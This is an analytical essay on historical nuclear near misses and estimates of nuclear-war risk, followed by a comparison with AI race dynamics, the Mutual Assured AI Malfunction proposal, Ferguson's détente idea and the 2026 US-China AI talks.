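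The smaller arsenals are progress. But the risk of nuclear war fell in the early 1990s mainly because the two governments had almost nothing left to fight over, and that is no longer true. The yearly risk is almost certainly higher than in 1995. It is probably lower than in October 1962, though nobody can show this. The fall in risk lasted about twenty years if it ended when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, or about thirty if it ended when Russia invaded Ukraine on a full scale in 2022, and neither is long enough to count as a lasting end to the danger.

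Some of what the two countries lost will be slow to rebuild. Their negotiators finished New START in about a year, compared with nine years for START I, because they could reuse START I's definitions and inspection methods and many of them had worked with that treaty. By December 2026, no American or Russian inspector had visited the other country's missile bases for more than six years. Official figures on nuclear arsenals are also disappearing. New START's data exchanges are over, Britain stopped publishing the size of its arsenal in 2021, and France did the same in March 2026.

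The fading memory of nuclear crises is harder to measure, but an officer who was 30 during the Soviet false alarm of 1983 would be 73 now, so almost nobody on duty today has personal experience of a nuclear crisis between the superpowers. The leaders' statements have weakened too. In 2022 the five powers said their ultimate goal was a world without nuclear weapons, but the Shenzhen declaration left this out.

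## Whether nuclear war was avoided by design or by luck

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Careful leaders, sound equipment and arms control may explain this, or the world may have been lucky. Much of the evidence comes from near misses, events that could have led to nuclear use but did not. People on both sides of the argument cite the same near misses, because a false alarm that somebody caught was a dangerous error that was also stopped in time. Interpreting each case therefore depends on its details, especially whether the outcome would have been the same with somebody else on duty.

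### A submarine and a lost plane

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The American crews who hunted them later that month did not know about the torpedoes. The submarines had extreme temperatures on board and equipment breakdowns (National Security Archive, 2012). On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to make one of the submarines, B-59, surface.

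Accounts of what happened next conflict. One crew member said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, mistook the practice charges for real ones, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to arm the nuclear torpedo, before another officer talked him into surfacing. The National Security Archive places the danger later, after B-59 had surfaced that night to charge its batteries. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was on the conning tower with Savitsky. He recalled planes passing 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinding searchlights and more than 300 shells. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, said in 2012 that Savitsky panicked, called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, and Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and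 called Savitsky back.

Savitsky's order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. None of the men who described the order had seen the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov had, but when he spoke in 1997 about that night, he mentioned neither a nuclear order nor his own part in stopping one. He did say a captain might have dived by instinct, and that once the submarine was under water, nobody would have asked whether the plane had fired at it or past it.

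If Ketov's account is right, the outcome depended on one calm officer and a blocked stairway. Only one of the four submarines had the brigade's chief of staff on board. The delay in passing on the order also helped, but nobody had designed it to restrain a captain.

On the same day, Captain Charles Maultsby, flying an American U-2 over the Arctic, got lost and flew deep into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters left Alaska to escort him home. Because of the crisis, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles instead of their usual ones. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's view that the only remaining control on these weapons was "the discipline of the individual pilots".

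Maultsby left Soviet airspace before the Soviet fighters reached him, so the Soviet and American fighters never met. Luck mattered more here than in any other well-known near miss, and it is hard to name any safeguard that worked. Commanders had let the flight go ahead in the middle of the crisis. They had also armed the American fighters with nuclear missiles in case Soviet bombers came, which created the risk that a clash with the Soviet fighters would turn nuclear.

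### False attacks on American screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed about 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching. The attack was a test scenario that had somehow entered the live display. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the cause was test software, not a training tape loaded by mistake, as newspapers had reported, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

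Harold Brown, the defence secretary, explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at the bomber command and the Pentagon noticed that the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no launches. An emergency conference judged the alarm false in less than six minutes, so nobody called the next level of conference, which would have included the president. No nuclear forces went on higher alert. But ten fighters took off, and so did the airborne command post from which the president would direct a nuclear war, although he was not aboard.

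Brown concluded that the system had corrected its own error. But the National Security Archive, drawing on later releases, reports that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the missiles appeared, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's six minutes. The most famous story about the alarm is also uncertain. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, remembered a call at three in the morning and said he was a minute away from phoning Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Notes from the time by his assistant, William Odom, suggest that Brzezinski may have combined two alarms in his memory.

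Several false alarms from this period are easy to confuse. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook an object from space for a submarine-launched missile, the National Security Archive reports. In June 1980 a NORAD computer began inserting the digit 2 into messages that should have reported zero missiles, so first 2 and then 200 missiles appeared to be coming. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that engineers had been unable to make it fail again.

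Here design deserves most of the credit. Officers could check the computers against satellites and radars, and who was on duty did not matter much. But all these alarms came when no one expected a war. Sagan has argued that officers might have done more than start engines if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a serious crisis. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

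### Petrov's alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack. It had probably mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for the flames of rocket engines. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) identifies the officer in command of the warning bunker as Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. He told his superiors that the alarm was false.

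Petrov knew the system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says he spent most of his time improving its software, and that the Soviet Union had put it into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. An officer who knew less about its faults might have trusted it more. Contradicting the computer also took courage, since the designers were proud that it assessed the signals without human help.

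Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war by himself. The computer had already sent the alarm up the chain of command, where at least three more command centres would have assessed it. If all of them had believed it, the General Staff and the political leaders could have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible but did not launch any missiles. Pavel Podvig, in an interview for Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020), describes the standard procedure as waiting for nuclear explosions on home territory. In the 1980s Soviet planners were also preparing to fire while an attack was still arriving, but only after the first explosions.

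The most important safeguard was therefore probably the decision, made years earlier, not to rely on warnings alone. Petrov's judgement was an additional safeguard. We can't know what would have happened if he had confirmed the attack. The preliminary command might have led to unusual activity that American intelligence noticed, and the Americans might have responded in kind.

### The Able Archer exercise

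Six weeks later NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an annual exercise called Able Archer. In the exercise's script, fighting spreads from Yemen and Soviet forces take Yugoslavia, Finland and Norway (Miles, 2021, *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*). Many historians have written that Soviet leaders mistook the exercise for preparations for a real attack and considered striking first.

The story began with Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain. He said that Moscow had sent its stations an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, and that RYaN, an intelligence project that looked for signs of a surprise attack, had added to the panic. In 1990 a presidential advisory board concluded that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The government's release of the board's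 report in 2015 made the story much more popular.

In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles finds no war scare in East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records. He writes that RYaN was a research project on using computers in intelligence, and that its staff settled the list of 292 warning signs only in 1986. A month before the Able Archer exercise, the head of KGB foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the basic decisions about RYaN were still to come. East German officers knew the exercise's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's real view of the situation. The Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body, met on 15 November and discussed only domestic matters, although it had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a South Korean airliner.

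Miles also answers the strongest evidence on the other side, that some Soviet air and missile units raised their alert. Those units returned to normal on 9 November, the day the script moved to nuclear weapons. Soviet leaders who feared a disguised attack would hardly have lowered the alert then. Nobody has found Gordievsky's telegram in the archives.

Kaplan (2021), writing in Slate, drew the opposite conclusion from newly released American documents. According to intelligence in them, the commander of a Soviet air army in Eastern Europe ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. This is troubling, but it is evidence about one commander, not the Politburo. Some Politburo records are still secret, and the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was working from his sickbed, so important conversations may have left no record. Miles replies that the officials who would have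 visited Andropov are largely the ones who later denied that there was a scare.

Miles is convincing about the leaders in Moscow, but his evidence is weaker on what frightened officers at an air base might have done. On the American side, the safeguard depended on one person, Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, who saw the Soviet alert and advised against raising the American alert level in response. If Miles is right, a matching alert would probably have been harmless, but Perroots could not have known that.

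Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, warns against the opposite mistake of treating the exercise as proof that the nuclear balance was stable. If nobody in Moscow expected an attack, the exercise did little to test that stability. He considers Petrov's alarm arguably more revealing, if Soviet officers doubted their equipment because they thought an American attack unlikely. But they may have doubted it only because it was new.

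### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, American and Norwegian scientists launched a rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Its path resembled that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine, and Russian planners feared that a single high-altitude explosion might blind their radars before a larger attack. The scientists had notified Russia of the launch, but the message did not reach the radar crews.

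The next day President Yeltsin announced that he had, for the first time, used the "nuclear briefcase" through which he would authorise a nuclear attack. Peter Pry, a former CIA analyst, called this the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the alert went automatically to the briefcase but reportedly never reached the crews who launch missiles. Podvig doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene a day later. Russia's army was doing badly in Chechnya at the time, and a Russian newspaper suggested that Yeltsin wanted to remind the West of his nuclear weapons.

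Podvig gives the incident 3 out of 10 for danger, which seems about right. Radar operators could see within minutes that the rocket was heading away from Russia. The Russian system was not designed to respond to a single missile, and relations with the West were fairly good. Chatham House compares this case with those of 1983 partly to see how much the political climate affects nuclear decisions. The failure to pass on a routine notice was still serious, and it would have been more dangerous in a year like 1983.

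### Four explanations for the absence of war

Kenneth Waltz made the simplest case for design in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). Leaders can misjudge the outcome of an ordinary war, but they all know what a nuclear war would do, so they become careful. The missile crisis fits this argument, since Kennedy and Khrushchev both made concessions to end it. But deterrence works on people who are deciding whether to start a war. It could not keep Maultsby on course, and it may not have restrained Savitsky, who thought the war might already have begun.

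In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan studied the organisations that handle nuclear weapons, drawing on the theory that accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to correct mistakes. Extra safeguards can make such a system harder to understand and so add new ways for it to fail. Officers also have reasons to hide failures from superiors and the public, and an organisation cannot learn much from failures it does not admit. The submarine commanders left what had happened on B-59 out of the mission report they drafted for the leadership in Moscow, and they tried to keep the story quiet for almost forty years.

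Sagan's argument is better at explaining why near misses happen than why none of them led to war. One answer is luck. Benoît Pelopidas, in *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), argues that scholars and officials tend to leave it out because they take a good outcome as proof that somebody was in control. He is right that this is a bad inference, but "luck" can become a name for whatever nobody has explained yet. Luck partly explains why Petrov was on that shift, but not why he knew the software.

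John Mueller argued in *The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons* (1988) that the leaders who had lived through the Second World War did not want to repeat it, and that both superpowers were fairly content with what they had. In his view, avoiding war therefore required neither nuclear deterrence nor much luck. This would help explain why officers so often disbelieved the attack warnings on their screens, but a war could still have started by accident even if neither side wanted one.

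Mueller's and Waltz's arguments together probably explain why no leader chose war, without appealing to luck. They don't cover the events of 27 October 1962, when the leaders of both countries were trying to avoid war but did not know about some of the ways it might start.

### What eighty years without a nuclear war can show

The table extends the earlier calculation for a constant yearly risk from 50 years to 80 and adds a higher level of risk. The last column shows how the record should change the beliefs of someone who initially thought the three levels equally likely.

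| Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without nuclear war | Belief in this level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 92 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 percent | 45 percent | 32 percent |
| 5 percent | 2 percent | 1 percent |

Survival therefore almost rules out an average risk as high as 5 percent, but it only doubles the odds that the risk was 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent. The difference between those two matters greatly to anyone deciding whether to live with nuclear weapons for another century.

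The real risk has not been constant. If the missile crisis had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war and every other year carried no risk, the chance of avoiding nuclear war over the whole period would be 67 percent. The record therefore fits this pattern of risk quite well too.

Near misses seem to offer more information. If there were ten of them and each had a 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of escaping all ten would be 0.9^10, or 35 percent. That is equivalent to a constant risk of about 1.3 percent a year. If each had a 1 percent chance, the chance of escaping all ten would be 90 percent, equivalent to a yearly risk of about 0.13 percent.

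The argument depends on that 10 percent, which nobody can observe. Ten escapes in a row do not establish that figure, since they would happen about 5 percent of the time even if each event had a 26 percent chance of ending in war. An analyst has to estimate the probability of each step that did not happen. For Petrov's alarm, an analyst might assume a 50 percent chance that another officer would have confirmed the attack, a 20 percent chance that his superiors would have believed it, and a 5 percent chance that the leaders would have fired before any explosion. Multiplying these gives a 0.5 percent chance of war. Doubling all three gives 4 percent, and it would be hard to prove either set of numbers wrong.

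The steps also depend on each other. An atmosphere that makes a duty officer believe an alarm will make a general more likely to believe it too, so several layers of checking can fail together, which would raise the number. But the first accounts of a near miss often leave out the checks that remained, as they did with Petrov, and a fuller account lowers the number.

### Published estimates

Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who has worked on nuclear risk for many years, estimates the chance of a major nuclear war at around 1 percent a year, meaning somewhere between a third of a percent and 3 percent. Over the 85-year life of a child born today, the chance of such a war would be between 25 and 92 percent.

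Hellman's method comes from engineering. Before July 2000 the supersonic airliner Concorde had never had a fatal crash, so a simple count of crashes made it look safe. But its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. In the July 2000 crash, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured and the leaking fuel caught fire. An analyst who had studied the first two steps could have seen the danger in advance. Hellman wants to treat nuclear crises in the same way, as early steps in a sequence that ends in war.

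The comparison has a weak point, because engineers had many tyre failures to study and could test how fuel burns. For B-59, Hellman suggests a chance of around 25 percent that the crew would have used the torpedo, because one of the two officers involved wanted to. But this estimate relies on a disputed story and a sample of two people. It also covers only the chance that a torpedo would have hit American ships, after which Kennedy would still have had to decide how to respond.

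Hellman gets his overall figure by setting an upper and a lower limit, not by adding up such paths. He argues that 10 percent a year is too high, because the world has survived since 1955, and that 0.1 percent is too low, so he takes the order of magnitude in between, 1 percent. The lower limit is doubtful. Hellman reasons that at 0.1 percent a year the world would last about a thousand years, that one might expect 15 crises like that of 1962 in that time, and that at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.

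Participants in the 1962 crisis disagreed about how likely it was to lead to war. Kennedy later put the odds of war between one in three and even, while McGeorge Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. With one such crisis every 66 years, a one-in-three chance of nuclear war in each gives a yearly risk of about 0.5 percent. Bundy's figure gives 0.015 percent, and at that risk 15 such crises would have only a 14 percent chance of causing a nuclear war. Bundy's estimate was probably too low, since nobody in Washington knew about the nuclear torpedoes or the warheads intended for use against an invasion force, but Hellman's lower limit holds only if it was far too low.

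*A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett, 2018) sets out 14 routes to nuclear war, which differ in whether a conventional war comes first, whether a false alarm is involved, and so on. It also lists 60 historical incidents that might have escalated. The paper does not estimate a total probability, but its list is useful for checking other people's estimates. If each of the 60 incidents had carried a 10 percent risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding nuclear war in all of them would have been about 0.2 percent, so the average risk must have been much lower. With an average risk of 1 percent, the chance would have been about 55 percent.

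In their 2023 review, the National Academies describe how analysts have used war games, expert judgement, game theory and models of equipment failure to assess the risk of nuclear war. Their history of these methods gives no overall figure for that risk. They show that analysts have been much better at the engineering questions. American weapon designers, for example, must keep the chance of a significant nuclear explosion below one in a million if a warhead's conventional explosive goes off at a single point. Few studies have examined in detail how such an accident during a crisis might lead to war.

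The Academies also compare a false warning in Hawaii in January 2018 with a hypothetical one in North Korea. In Hawaii, other sensors showed no attack, the officers admitted their mistake at once, and hardly anyone expected North Korea to strike. North Korea has fewer sensors, its officers might be afraid to admit an error, and its leaders had more reason to expect an attack. A risk estimate based on American and Soviet experience may therefore be far too low for a newer nuclear state.

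One percent is still a reasonable guess, but it is based on only a few crises, and no measurement rules out 0.2 percent.

### The people who are missing from the record

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a further problem in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). A disaster that kills everyone leaves no one to look back on it, so people will always see a past without such disasters, however likely they were. If they estimate the risk from that past without correcting for this, they will tend to underestimate it.

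If 1,000 worlds each had a 1 percent risk of nuclear war a year, about 447 would have had no nuclear war after 80 years. If nuclear war killed everyone, only those 447 worlds would still have historians. The historians would find the same record of no nuclear war if the risk were 0.1 percent a year, so they couldn't use that record to tell which risk they had faced.

Now suppose that a nuclear war kills half the population. Most of the unlucky worlds still have historians, who know very well that there was a war. If we count people and not worlds, about 62 percent of the survivors would see a clean record at a risk of 1 percent a year, compared with 96 percent at a risk of 0.1 percent. A clean record would then favour the lower risk by a factor of about 1.6. Without any selection effect the factor would be 2.1, so the correction is real but modest. If only a tenth of the population survived,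 the factor would fall to 1.1. (Philosophers disagree about whether to count people in this way at all.)

Most nuclear wars that might have happened since 1945 would have left many survivors, especially in the 1950s, when arsenals were smaller. A war in which one side used a few battlefield weapons would have left almost as many people to study it. The absence of even a small nuclear war is therefore fairly good evidence that the risk was not very high, even allowing for the fact that nobody would be alive to study a war that killed everyone.

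A more ordinary selection effect probably matters more, which is that historians can study only the near misses that somebody reported. For many years, almost nobody knew about the false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis, some of which involved NORAD. Secrecy makes the list of near misses too short, while journalists and retired officers have reasons to make the known cases sound more dramatic. These errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

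### What would count as evidence of design

A single alarm that ended well is weak evidence of good design. Better evidence would be a safeguard designed for that kind of failure that worked repeatedly with different people on duty. The separate satellites and radars used to check the alarms of 1979 and 1980 come close to this, but the stairway on B-59 was not meant as a safeguard.

A safeguard should also work when people are frightened. Most of the well-recorded false alarms happened outside a crisis, so they show how officers behave when they already think an attack is unlikely. The false warnings of October 1962 are more useful because the officers who received them had good reason to expect a war. We would probably learn more from fuller records of how those officers made their decisions than from another estimate of the yearly risk of nuclear war.

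It would also help to know whether armed forces reported their failures and fixed the causes. The American record is mixed. NORAD launched fighters in response to a false alarm in November 1979 but not in June 1980, so it had learned something. But the Pentagon focused on a faulty 46-cent chip, while Sagan saw deeper faults in how engineers had designed the command system. Much of the Soviet record is still closed.

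The Soviet practice of waiting for actual explosions before firing may have the best claim to be a safeguard that worked by design. It made a false alarm survivable even if every officer believed it. But a government can change such a policy for sensible reasons. The United States added an option to launch under attack to its war plans in the late 1970s, and China is now preparing to launch on warning.

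## Incentives for restraint with nuclear weapons and with AI

Governments limited nuclear and biological weapons when they expected restraint to serve them better than more competition. Inspections helped them keep their agreements but were not why they made them. Whether governments can follow any of these precedents with AI therefore depends first on what a country would gain by pulling ahead and lose by holding back.

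### Why more warheads stopped helping

Once a country is sure that it can retaliate after a surprise attack, extra warheads add little to its security. If the 82 surviving missiles in the earlier example would not deter a rival, 164 probably wouldn't either. The country can therefore accept a limit on its arsenal without feeling much less safe. Boudreaux and colleagues argue in a 2025 study, which Hatz reviewed, that even the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other.

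This levelling-off gave supporters of arms control a plausible answer to the question of how large an arsenal was enough. It did not stop the arms race by itself, because planners also wanted warheads to aim at the other side's weapons.

Nobody has a similar answer for AI. Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a way to speed up all later military innovation. A country with a lead could use it to get better missiles, better defences and still better AI. Its rivals would not know of any level at which they could safely stop. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will agree on limits until they share some idea of what "AI stability" would mean.

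### How long a lead lasts

A lead is worth much less if rivals can copy it quickly. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI company Anthropic that within six to eighteen months others would match its Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws in software. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage brief. An essay from West Point's Modern War Institute adds that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, take years or decades to spread through an economy. The country that uses AI best may therefore gain more than the one that invents it.

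This reassuring view has two problems. First, a rival that steals a model still needs chips to run it, and Ferguson quotes Anthropic's claim that with tighter export controls the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Second, if AI speeds up research, a lead of a few months may matter much more than it sounds. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think that technology is likely to advance by a century's worth in a decade if nobody agrees to slow down. At that pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

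The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted slightly less than five years and did not let the United States dictate terms to the Soviet Union. A five-year lead in AI would probably not let one nuclear power defeat another, unless it included a way to neutralise nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI could expose retaliatory forces

A country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can come second in AI without endangering its survival. The worst fears about an AI race between nuclear powers therefore depend heavily on whether AI could find those weapons or stop them in flight.

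Today no government could count on disarming a major nuclear rival, because it could not find all the submarines and mobile launchers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) suggests that this could change by the mid-2030s if AI-assisted research cuts the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. The country leading in AI could then quickly build what it needs for a disarming attack, and a country with weaker AI would struggle to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues list three possible breakthroughs: sensors that make the ocean "transparent", ways to pinpoint mobile launchers, and a missile defence that stops any surviving missiles. Navies cannot adapt quickly. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of America's new missile submarines began in 2020 and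 should finish in 2031.

The five submarines in the earlier example carried 80 missiles. If a rival has a 50 percent chance of finding and sinking each submarine, 40 missiles survive on average, and the chance of losing all five submarines is about 3 percent. If the rival's chance is 90 percent, 8 missiles survive on average, and the chance of losing all five is 59 percent. So a rival would need very good tracking before an attack looked tempting. The chances of losing all five assume that each submarine's fate is independent of the others'. A sensor that worked against one would probably work against the rest, which makes a total loss more likely.

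AI could also help the side that is hiding its weapons. In the Modern War Institute essay's scenario, underwater drones imitate a missile submarine. With four convincing decoys for each real submarine, the attacker would have to sink 25 targets at nearly the same time. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome such countermeasures. A disarming attack also has to work everywhere on the first attempt, so the attacker would have to trust a system that nobody could fully test.

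A deliberate attack of this kind therefore looks unlikely for some years. Fear of such an attack could do harm much sooner. Rendall and colleagues point out that even groundless fear may make governments quick to fire in a crisis. A government that expected its submarines to become detectable would have a strong reason to prepare to launch on warning, as China is already doing.

### What restraint would cost

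Nixon gave up biological weapons that cost little, that his generals hardly wanted, and that had no commercial market. By contrast, Ferguson assumes that four large technology companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion in AI over five years. He estimates that investors would need about $2.7 trillion in revenue a year to earn a reasonable return if spending reached the upper figure.

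Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, but governments could mostly separate them from the weapons. A country can run a reactor without owning a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty depends on that distinction. The distinction is much harder to draw for AI, because a model that helps a company find security flaws in its own software can also help an attacker find them.

Restraint need not mean giving up AI, however. A limit on training more capable models would leave the existing ones in use, so the main drawback would be delay. That would still be a serious drawback if the next models would have produced new medicines, and investors would lose money on data centres they had already paid for. Ferguson notes that a political group opposed to AI rules raised more than $125 million in a year, and cites a poll in which 76 percent of Americans wanted AI regulated. Public disgust helped to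 end the American germ weapons programme, but there was very little financial opposition to ending it.

### How disagreement about risk can block a bargain

As a simple example of how these considerations fit together, suppose that two governments are deciding whether to race towards much more powerful AI. Racing is worth *q* × *V* − *r* × *L* to each government, where *q* is its chance of winning, *V* the value of winning, *r* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and *L* the loss if it does. If both hold back, each gets *S*. Let *V* be 100, *L* 1,000, *S* 20 and *q* 0.5.

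| Risk of catastrophe | Value of racing | Value if both hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 50 − 50 = 0 | 20 |
| 3 percent | 50 − 30 = 20 | 20 |
| 1 percent | 50 − 10 = 40 | 20 |

Two governments that want the same things can still fail to agree if they estimate the risk differently. One that puts the risk at 5 percent wants an agreement, while one that puts it at 1 percent would rather race. The cautious government could offer to pay the other to stop, but it expects to gain only 20 from a halt and the optimistic one expects to lose 20, so no payment would leave both better off.

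Agreeing about the risk would not be enough either. Even if both governments accept the 5 percent figure, each still does worse by holding back alone, because it gives up its chance of winning and remains exposed to whatever its rival builds. Its payoff is then below zero, compared with zero for joining the race. Each therefore needs some assurance that the other has stopped.

The length of a lead also matters in this example. If rivals soon copy the winner, so that *V* is only 40, restraint is better at any risk above zero. If restraint gives up so much civilian value that *S* falls to 5, racing looks better until the risk exceeds 4.5 percent.

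Actual disagreement about the risk from AI is much wider than the gap between 1 and 5 percent. In a 2023 review quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. By contrast, after the tests of the 1950s, American and Soviet leaders did not doubt what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, even though they distrusted each other's intentions.

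### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter states from racing for AI dominance. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the rivals of a state that sought dominance might begin by secretly degrading its training runs, then move to overt cyberattacks, and bomb its data centres as a last resort. They would have reason to act whether they expected the state to control a superintelligence or lose control of it, because either outcome would threaten them. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that MAIM already describes the situation states are in.

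In the example, the threat of sabotage works by lowering *q*. If a government expects sabotage to cut its chance of winning from 50 to 20 percent, racing at a 1 percent risk is worth only 10, and even an optimist should prefer restraint. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) see another advantage in mutual deterrence: it slows both sides, whereas in a race each side tries to slow only its rival.

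Despite its name, MAIM works quite differently from mutual assured destruction, because sabotage is meant to stop a project before it is finished rather than punish an attack afterward. Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's reactor and the 2025 bombing of Iran's enrichment plants are closer precedents, but they are not encouraging. Iraq went on working in secret, and the bombing of Iran left inspectors unable to account for its enriched uranium.

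Critics of MAIM doubt that states would know when to act. Radioactive dust revealed the first Soviet bomb, but the Modern War Institute essay predicts no equivalent sign of the first superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states communicate in advance how they would escalate, and that they open their data centres to some scrutiny. They also include how to define thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no clean technical solution. One natural threshold is the point at which AI systems improve themselves with little human help. But companies are approaching it gradually, and AI coding agents already do much of the engineering, so a government might never see a clear moment to carry out its threat.

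Dispersed computing is another difficulty. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places and spread its work over many data centres, so destroying one centre may only delay the work. A defender of MAIM can reasonably reply that delay is enough if rivals are willing to repeat the attack, and that the largest training projects still need a great many chips. But repeated attacks on a nuclear power are much riskier than one.

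This makes escalation the most serious objection. The leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But they think a government might risk war, as Kennedy did over Cuba, if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues treat bombing as a last resort and recommend building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

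Nuclear deterrence became more stable as each side protected its weapons, but MAIM works only while each side's AI projects stay vulnerable to sabotage. A company that protects its model from thieves will often protect it from saboteurs too, and Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, also want much better security against theft. MAIM may describe how rivals would behave for a few years, but it is a poor basis for a lasting arrangement.

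### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, would rather have the United States and China negotiate. He compares America's lead in AI to its atomic monopoly from 1945 to 1949 and thinks the lead gives China reason to fear a crippling cyberattack. China might respond by taking control of the seas around Taiwan, whose factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips. It could begin without an invasion, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports. Ferguson thinks such a crisis is much closer than most experts assume.

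He proposes a détente based on AI arms control. The two countries would use their joint dominance to prevent anyone else from getting models as capable as Mythos, much as the superpowers did with nuclear weapons. American companies would also make a binding agreement to stop releasing increasingly advanced models to the public. He admits that the Soviet Union refused to discuss limits until it had caught up, but argues that China needs limits now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable.

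The nuclear record mostly counts against this last argument. Soviet objections to the Baruch Plan and China's reluctance to join nuclear talks suggest that a country that is behind has good reason to want limits on the leading country, but not to accept a freeze that keeps it behind. Ferguson partly answers this objection by calling on the United States to restrain itself first, though he sees little sign that it will.

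His proposal to limit the spread of dangerous models is more promising, since both governments would be safer if criminals and terrorists did not have them. But the superpowers had decades to organise non-proliferation because fissile material was hard to make. If others can match a model within eighteen months, the two governments could delay the spread of comparable models but probably not prevent it.

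### The talks of autumn 2026

The two governments have begun to talk, but about much less than Ferguson wants. In September 2026 their officials discussed AI for the first time within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each side alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the talks, although the controls probably matter more to the balance between the two countries than anything they did discuss.

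Xi Jinping arrived in Washington a few days later. Trump said he wanted to leave the subject of AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). But on 25 September the White House announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear what would count as an incident. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in mid-November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

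The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents had a similar weakness, but governments may be more tempted to stay silent about accidents with AI. A government that reported losing control of a model would reveal how capable the model was, and might damage one of its country's most valuable companies.

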